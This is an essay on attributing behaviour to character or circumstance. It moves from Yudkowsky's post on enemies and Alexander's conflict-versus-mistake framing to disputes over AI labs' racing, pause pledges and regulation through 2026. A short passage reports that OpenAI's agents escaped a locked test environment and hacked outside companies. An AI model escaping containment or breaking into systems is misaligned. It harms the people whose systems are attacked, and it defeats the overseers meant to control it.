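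Yudkowsky advises asking what situation people think they are in, which may differ from the one they are actually in. The difference matters a great deal when he discusses enemies.

In *Are Your Enemies Innately Evil?*, Yudkowsky observes that the bias seems to grow stronger when somebody does something we disapprove of. His main example is the nineteen hijackers of September 11, 2001. He asks whether they saw America as a beacon of freedom but were "born with a mutant disposition that made them hate freedom". He finds it far more likely that they thought they were doing right. Hardly anybody sees himself as a villain, so an explanation that makes the enemy look bad in his own eyes is probably false. With a different upbringing, Yudkowsky writes, the same men might have become police officers.

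He thinks people resist this partly because, in a political fight, "the enemy is evil" is an argument for one's own side, and partisans feel obliged to support every such argument. They compete to denounce the enemy, and anyone who corrects an exaggeration looks like a traitor, even if they are only defending the truth. People may also fear that if they understand an enemy, they will have to forgive him.

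Yudkowsky thinks this fear is mistaken. The hijackers' sincerity did not make their beliefs true or justify their act, and it gave the passengers who fought back on United Flight 93 no reason to stand aside. If an army is invading, its victims may have to kill people who in another world could have been their friends. He calls that a tragedy, but thinks it would be a worse one if the victims let themselves be killed. His argument is about understanding and predicting enemies, so a person can accept all of it and still fight them.

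### How well the argument holds up

The hijackers are a difficult example for an argument about what is common. Many people shared their religion and their grievances against the United States, but almost none of them flew an airliner into a building. By Kelley's covariation test, this suggests that something about the hijackers themselves led to the attack.

Yudkowsky can answer this with an example from his earlier post. People sometimes ask him why he wants to save the world, as though he must have had a traumatic childhood. He replies that his beliefs are unusual and may need explaining, but that wanting to save the world is a fairly normal response for someone who holds them. Likewise, the unusual thing about the hijackers may have been their beliefs.

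This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the hijackers were born wicked, but it doesn't show that their characters were ordinary by 2001. Other people with much the same beliefs stayed at home, so belief can't be the whole explanation. Beliefs can also produce lasting hatreds. The Egyptian Islamist Sayyid Qutb taught that people are truly free only under God's law, and someone who accepts this may hate what Americans call freedom and think well of himself for hating it. Yudkowsky's flat statement that the hijackers "did not hate freedom" therefore goes further than his argument supports. In judging whether a man will attack again, it matters much more whether his hatred will last than whether he was born with it.

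The claim that everyone is the hero of his own story also needs qualifying. The Palestinians in Waytz and colleagues' survey rated their own side's hatred almost as high as its love. They may well have thought the hatred justified, so they could still have seen themselves as heroes. But people do sometimes admit to motives that look ugly to outsiders, so Yudkowsky is wrong to suggest that we must be misreading an enemy's mind whenever we attribute to him a motive that makes him look bad.

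His vending-machine example also relies on the actor–observer asymmetry. Malle's review found this asymmetry only for negative acts, but those are the acts people hold against their enemies.

Yudkowsky allows that, more rarely, an accurate view of an enemy's mind will be horrifying, as with true psychopaths or people whose beliefs have "utterly destroyed their sanity". The exception for psychopaths is sensible and fits an argument about probabilities. The second exception is awkward, because someone could easily apply it to the hijackers, and he gives no test for excluding them.

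*In Defense of the Fundamental Attribution Error*, a pseudonymous 2015 post on LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, made a more basic challenge. It argued that judging by character is a useful rule that psychologists have tested mainly where it fails. A stranger who writes a rambling, stupid article may have been tired, but he is also quite likely to be a bad writer. Tiredness would be the better explanation only if he had a record of good articles. The post argued that people make a more serious error when they excuse themselves. Someone who keeps kicking vending machines, for example, should perhaps admit to having poor self-control instead of blaming the bus.

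Commenters replied that the post offered no evidence about how accurate such judgments are in everyday life, and the author conceded that he had found none either way. One commenter had taught just over fifty students and thought he had seriously misjudged only three on first impression. Another had decided that some shop assistants were grumpy people, until she came in earlier in the day and found them much more cheerful.

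The author also argued that a wrong guess about someone's personality does little harm, because people can revise it later. That may be true of shop assistants, but people who decide that an enemy is evil tend to stop talking to him, and then have fewer chances to find out that they were wrong.

### Mistakes and conflicts of interest

The enemy Yudkowsky describes acts on beliefs that may be false, so better information might in principle change his mind. Other opponents understand the facts but want something different. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, discussed this distinction in January 2018 in *Conflict Vs. Mistake*, crediting the idea to a commenter called no_bear_so_low.

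In his deliberately exaggerated account, mistake theorists treat politics as medicine. The state is ill, and everyone is a doctor arguing about the cure. Mistake theorists consider debate essential, distrust passion, and don't care who paid for an argument if it is good. Conflict theorists treat politics as war between groups with different interests, usually a rich elite and everybody else. They expect debate to settle little, as when an employee asks the boss for a raise. The employee and boss may argue politely about fairness, but both know they are on opposite sides and that the outcome will depend mostly on how much power each has.

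Each theory also explains why people hold the other. Mistake theorists think conflict theorists are mistaken and have never learned to look for stupidity before malice. Conflict theorists think mistake theorists are on the enemy's side, or at best don't realise that staying neutral helps the powerful. Alexander, who had long written as a mistake theorist, still thought conflict theory was "probably a less helpful way of viewing the world", but he was less sure than before and regretted having treated it as a simple error. Richard Ngo, in *In defence of conflict theory* (2018), disagreed even with this.

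In *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018), Alexander collected replies from readers who thought he had drawn the line between conflict theory and mistake theory in the wrong place. He had illustrated the mistake theorist's love of open debate with the example of a hospital, owned by the drug company Pfizer, that fires any doctor who prescribes a competitor's drugs. A reader called unknought pointed out that a patient there would have an excellent reason to be a conflict theorist, since the owner's interests really are opposed to hers, and Alexander agreed. Another reader, John Schilling, argued that mistake theorists needn't deny that people are selfish. They can hold that nearly every clash of interests has a negotiated settlement that would leave both sides better off than a fight, and that the mistake is failing to negotiate it.

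People with conflicting interests need not be evil. The boss who refuses a raise may be a kind man with a limited budget, and his successor would probably refuse it too. By Kelley's test, that suggests the job explains the refusal. Explaining behavior by people's interests is therefore often a way of explaining it by their situation, and someone can believe that his opponents will never change their minds without thinking badly of their characters.

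Alexander half recognised this when he divided each theory into an easy and a hard version. Easy conflict theorists think that cartoon villains cause the world's problems. Hard conflict theorists blame clashes between values that an outsider can understand, such as the wish to end poverty through modern industry and the wish to preserve traditional cultures. Easy mistake theorists think that stupid people are getting simple questions wrong, while hard mistake theorists think the questions are difficult. Only easy conflict theorists see their opponents as evil. But easy mistake theorists also blame disagreement on a defect in their opponents, and someone who attributes every disagreement to stupidity may be committing Ross's error as much as someone who attributes it to malice.

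It is easy to confuse interests with character. When Alexander looked for data in *SSC Survey Data On Models Of Political Conflict* (2018), one of the closest questions he could find was whether intellectual or moral failure better explains why people are wrong about politics. A tenant who thinks her landlord opposes rent control because he wants more rent would find that question hard to answer, since she may not think he is either confused or a bad man.

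Disagreements often turn into fights when one side suspects the other of lying. A reader called Butlerian said he argues in good faith until he thinks there are paid shills in the discussion, then reads only to find flaws and refuses to be persuaded. Alexander answered that he almost never believes anyone is a paid shill, apart from lobbyists and publicists. A think tank with an agenda doesn't need to pay people to lie, because it can hire people who already agree with it. Their work may be badly biased, and its funding is a good reason to check it, but they believe what they say.

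Another reader, Fluffy Buffalo, thought conflict theory could be self-fulfilling. If enough people refuse to compromise because they believe their opponents are power-hungry and uncompromising, their opponents have good reason to stop compromising too. Each side can then cite the other's behaviour as proof that it was right.

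## Character and circumstance in disputes over AI, 2014 to December 2026

The heads of the largest AI companies warn that their technology could escape human control, but they keep building it. They usually cite competition as the reason, while many of their critics blame greed or recklessness. Other critics doubt the warnings and look for a motive behind them.

### How a company can race against its own wishes

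The explanation based on competition draws heavily on Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm earns $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so together the farms lose all their profits. A waste filter costs $300 a month. If everyone runs one, each farm earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only the $1 his own waste costs him. If all the farmers reason this way, they all earn nothing, even if none of them is unusually greedy.

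Alexander saw the same pattern in arms races and ruthless markets. The blog Nintil replied that he was too pessimistic because he seemed to assume that people are completely selfish, and that niceness has a chance if they are even slightly less selfish than that.

Writers on AI call the pattern race dynamics, meaning competition in which each developer moves faster than it would wish because it expects its rivals to do so. Suppose there are only two companies, and score each outcome by how good it is for one of them:

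| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

Both companies would rather slow down together, for a payoff of 3 each, than race together, for 1 each. But each does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to slow down is worth little because either company would gain by breaking it.

Now suppose the companies' leaders fear AI so much that they would rather slow down together than win the race alone, so the payoff for racing alone drops from 4 to 2. Each company now wants to slow down if the other does. If a company thinks the chance that its rival will slow down is q, slowing is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Slowing is better only if q is above one half. So two companies that sincerely want to slow down may still race because neither trusts the other. The correspondence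 bias could make this worse, since each would see its rival racing, conclude that the rival is reckless by nature, and lower its estimate of q.

According to Lawfare, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Such an agreement may be legally risky. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes fears inside AI companies that working together on safety could bring antitrust investigations.

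In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic whatever its rivals did, but said that limiting the speed of progress would require companies to coordinate, and that some forms of coordination would need government support. In November he proposed a law with five elements, including a waiting period before a new model may help to build its successors (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He still considers a general pause infeasible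 and undesirable. He also defends competing at the front, arguing that other companies copy a leader's safety practices, though he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic is adopting a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure to satisfy investors and keep pace with rivals. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants the race to stop, wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the offer was so inadequate it left him nearly speechless.

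Two AI companies have slowed down on their own. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI paused training after its AI agents escaped a locked test environment in July and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Competition seems to limit how long a company will wait, but companies still have some choice.

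### Choice, culture and the people who stay

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, the Center for AI Safety and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than a thousand people had signed within a week.

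Most of this concerns conduct, which a reader can check without knowing anyone's motives. The word "reckless" is closer to a judgment of character. Anthropic answered the wider criticism by saying it had tried to show that a company can both build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained true to that vision.

Some critics had worked at the companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September because he thought AI could cause human extinction. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that he accused the company of "gambling with our lives". By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, and he called the company's culture "broken". That month Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged employees who put safety first to leave the leading companies.

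A company's culture can count as either character or circumstance. A broken culture is a trait of OpenAI, but it is part of the situation for an engineer who works there. Something similar may be happening at Anthropic, which now has more than 5,000 employees. Former employees and others told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. If so, the company could become less careful even if no individual employee did.

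Yudkowsky's explanation of the race has stayed fairly close to his 2007 advice about enemies. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare AI developers to alchemists, who worked without a science that could tell them what was possible. They also compare the companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings more money, the top rung kills everybody, and nobody knows where the top is. Both comparisons explain the developers' behavior by error and incentives, without assuming that they are evil.

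Soares is harsher when he writes alone. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under his username, So8res (2026), he says that AI executives excuse themselves by claiming that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. He isn't sure whether that can justify building a dangerous technology, but he is confident that anyone who does so on those grounds has an even greater duty to try to "change the circumstances". He thinks Anthropic is failing in that duty, and he calls its public communications "slimy".

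Under Soares's argument, the pressure can be real and the executives still responsible for how they respond to it. The executives also helped create that pressure. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. In doing so, they gave OpenAI another competitor. Five years later they sold shares to the public and took on more of the investor pressure that now helps explain the 14 days. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes how companies that loosen their safety commitments also speed up the race, which gives everyone a reason to loosen them further.

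The race also affects who takes part. People who think the work is too dangerous refuse to join or eventually resign, as Coxon did, and those who remain are more likely to find the risk acceptable. The remaining executives behave alike partly because they are the sort of people who were willing to take the job. If the most worried employees follow Bengio's advice, they will stop contributing to the race, but they will also leave it to people who worry less.

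### Charges against people who warn of AI risk

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when a dominant company shapes the rules to protect itself instead of the public. Sacks repeated the charge after Amodei's November essay. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that big companies can afford the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but businesses making many small custom models cannot.

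There is some evidence for this beyond the general economics. In October 2026 somebody leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted. It would have overridden so much state law that Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who is very worried about AI risk, did not think it clearly better than passing nothing (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). But according to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to reduce the burden on smaller companies that are not at the frontier. Safety advocates also have their own reason to want rules on small models, since people can download some of them and remove the safeguards.

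Sacks's charge combines a claim about Anthropic's interests with one about Amodei's honesty. The first, that strict rules would help Anthropic, may well be true of some rules. The second, suggested by the word "fear-mongering", is that Amodei spreads fears he knows to be exaggerated, and it needs separate evidence. Sacks himself said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". People who panic are sincere, so panic and a cunning strategy are different explanations, though both could be true of different people.

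The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that frightening predictions about AI are hype that makes the product look more powerful than it is. They see people who promise salvation by AI and people who predict doom as closely related, and argue that both distract the public from harms that are already happening. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks Anthropic has worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about ordinary errors and misuse. She says it marketed itself with a "veneer of safety".

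Safety does help Anthropic sell its products and attract staff, and Amodei says openly that many people joined because of the company's responsible practices. But the claim that the technology is mostly hype has become harder to defend. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies, and unreleased Claude models have found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards. Hype also doesn't explain why someone like Coxon would give up his job to issue the same warning. These replies don't refute Khlaaf's complaint about priorities, because a powerful technology can also cause fraud and ordinary errors that deserve more attention.

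A third explanation is ideology. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper, they argue that both the pursuit of human-level AI and much of the fear of it grew out of these movements, which they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. People in AI do have social ties to these movements. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many were effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.

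However, people who share an origin can have different aims. Soares wants the race to stop, and Amodei leads one of the companies in it, though both come from circles that Gebru and Torres describe. Others who worry about AI, such as Bengio, came to that concern through ordinary computer science. An ideology's followers may also hold its beliefs sincerely, for good or bad reasons. Showing that a belief has ugly origins does not show that it is false or that the people who now hold it are bad.

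The groups can still work together. Torres, Soares and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development, all signed the November statement. They disagree about the future of AI and about each other's ideas, but they agreed on a description of what one company was doing.

People who warn of AI risk also impute motives, often suspecting that investors who oppose regulation are protecting their investments. Sacks is an obvious target, since *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that he still had stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI. Amodei warns of the risks himself, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he criticises "doomerism", which he says includes thinking about AI risks in a "quasi-religious way". That may describe some people, but it doesn't help anyone decide how high the risk is.

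### The abandoned promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if it could not make its models safe enough. It said the world might become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. To apply Kelley's covariation test, an observer checks whether others act the same way, whether this actor does so in other situations, and whether the act recurs.

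Other AI companies do act the same way. The headline of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the whole industry, and the physicist Max Tegmark told Axios that companies that once broadly prohibited military work now pursue it. This suggests that circumstances explain the behavior, but the comparison works best when the people compared are independent of each other, and these companies are not. Each retreat makes the next one more likely, and all the companies have leaders who were willing to enter the race.

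In other cases, Anthropic has sometimes accepted a cost. In the same month it refused the Pentagon's demand to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, although refusing put its government business at risk. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, thinks it sometimes does the right thing at substantial cost and at other times disappoints. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that it will do anything for money. The record is just as mixed on whether the act recurs. Anthropic adopted a shorter wait than its chief executive recommends, but it also delayed its next model.

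A company that sincerely came to believe that pausing alone was useless would explain its reasons in public, promise to stop if others did, let outsiders check on it, and push for rules that bind everyone. A company that only wanted to escape a burdensome promise would keep its safety slogans and resist anything enforceable. Anthropic has done most of what the sincere company would do. It agreed in October to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices, and it is asking for a law. But talking about a future agreement is easy while none is in sight. The best test of Anthropic's sincerity would come if its rivals verifiably slowed down, which they haven't done.

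Sincerity would not fully excuse Anthropic, either. It already had competitors when it made the promise, and a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when competitors don't pause. The pressure is still there, so whether Anthropic broke the promise because of its character or because of that pressure hardly matters to someone deciding whether to rely on its next difficult promise.

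### A chief executive asks for regulation

Amodei's calls for regulation are unusual for a chief executive, but not for the head of a leading AI company. Businesses have usually fought limits on competition, as VandeHei and Allen point out. But Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for shared limits, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed a call for a global pact, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft says there is "no path forward without regulation". Something about their position explains the agreement, but it could be what they know about the technology or what they stand to gain from the rules.

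Companies' opinions tend to match their business models. Mistral, whose models anyone can download and modify, complained to Axios that a safety report penalised open-source developers, and warned against letting a few companies decide what is safe for everyone. Like Amodei, it may be both sincere and self-interested.

Amodei has at least been consistent. He worked on the risks of AI in 2016, before Anthropic existed, so he can't have invented the concern to protect the company. His interests could still influence which rules he prefers, so the details of his proposals are more informative than his support for regulation. A self-interested chief executive would probably want a weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields companies that comply with it from lawsuits. The leaked October draft went some way towards overriding state laws. But Amodei writes in the November essay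 that states should be free to go further in most areas and that compliance should not protect companies from liability, in passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. These positions would be expensive for Anthropic if Congress adopted them. Whether the company lobbies for them will be worth watching.

Sacks has proposed a simpler test. He said in September that if the companies want to slow down, they don't need Washington's permission. Bolt (2026) reported this challenge approvingly in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. The test is fair up to a point, and under it Anthropic's six-week delay counts somewhat in Amodei's favour. But a company in the second version of the two-company race would sincerely want a law and still refuse to slow down very far without one.

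### What a motive can and cannot show

Motives matter most when people have to take someone's word. Outsiders can't see what happens inside Anthropic, so if Amodei says that a delay had nothing to do with a safety incident, it is reasonable to remember that he runs a company with a share price. A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more trust, but such statements are easy to misidentify. Companies put warnings in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in Anthropic's share prospectus may be less of an admission than it sounds.

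Independent checks reduce the need for trust. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, so people no longer have to rely on Amodei's word alone that AI is speeding up its own development.

Anyone can check an argument's premises and logic, whatever the motive of the person making it. If a 60-day wait would keep a new model from immediately improving its successor, it would do so even if Amodei proposed it to annoy OpenAI. His motive is a good reason to look for evidence he may have left out, but the motive itself is not evidence against the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects without settling whether Amodei is sincere. He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, and asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

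Sacks's investments are likewise a reason to check his claim that small companies could not afford the new rules. Checking it means finding out what the rules would cost them.
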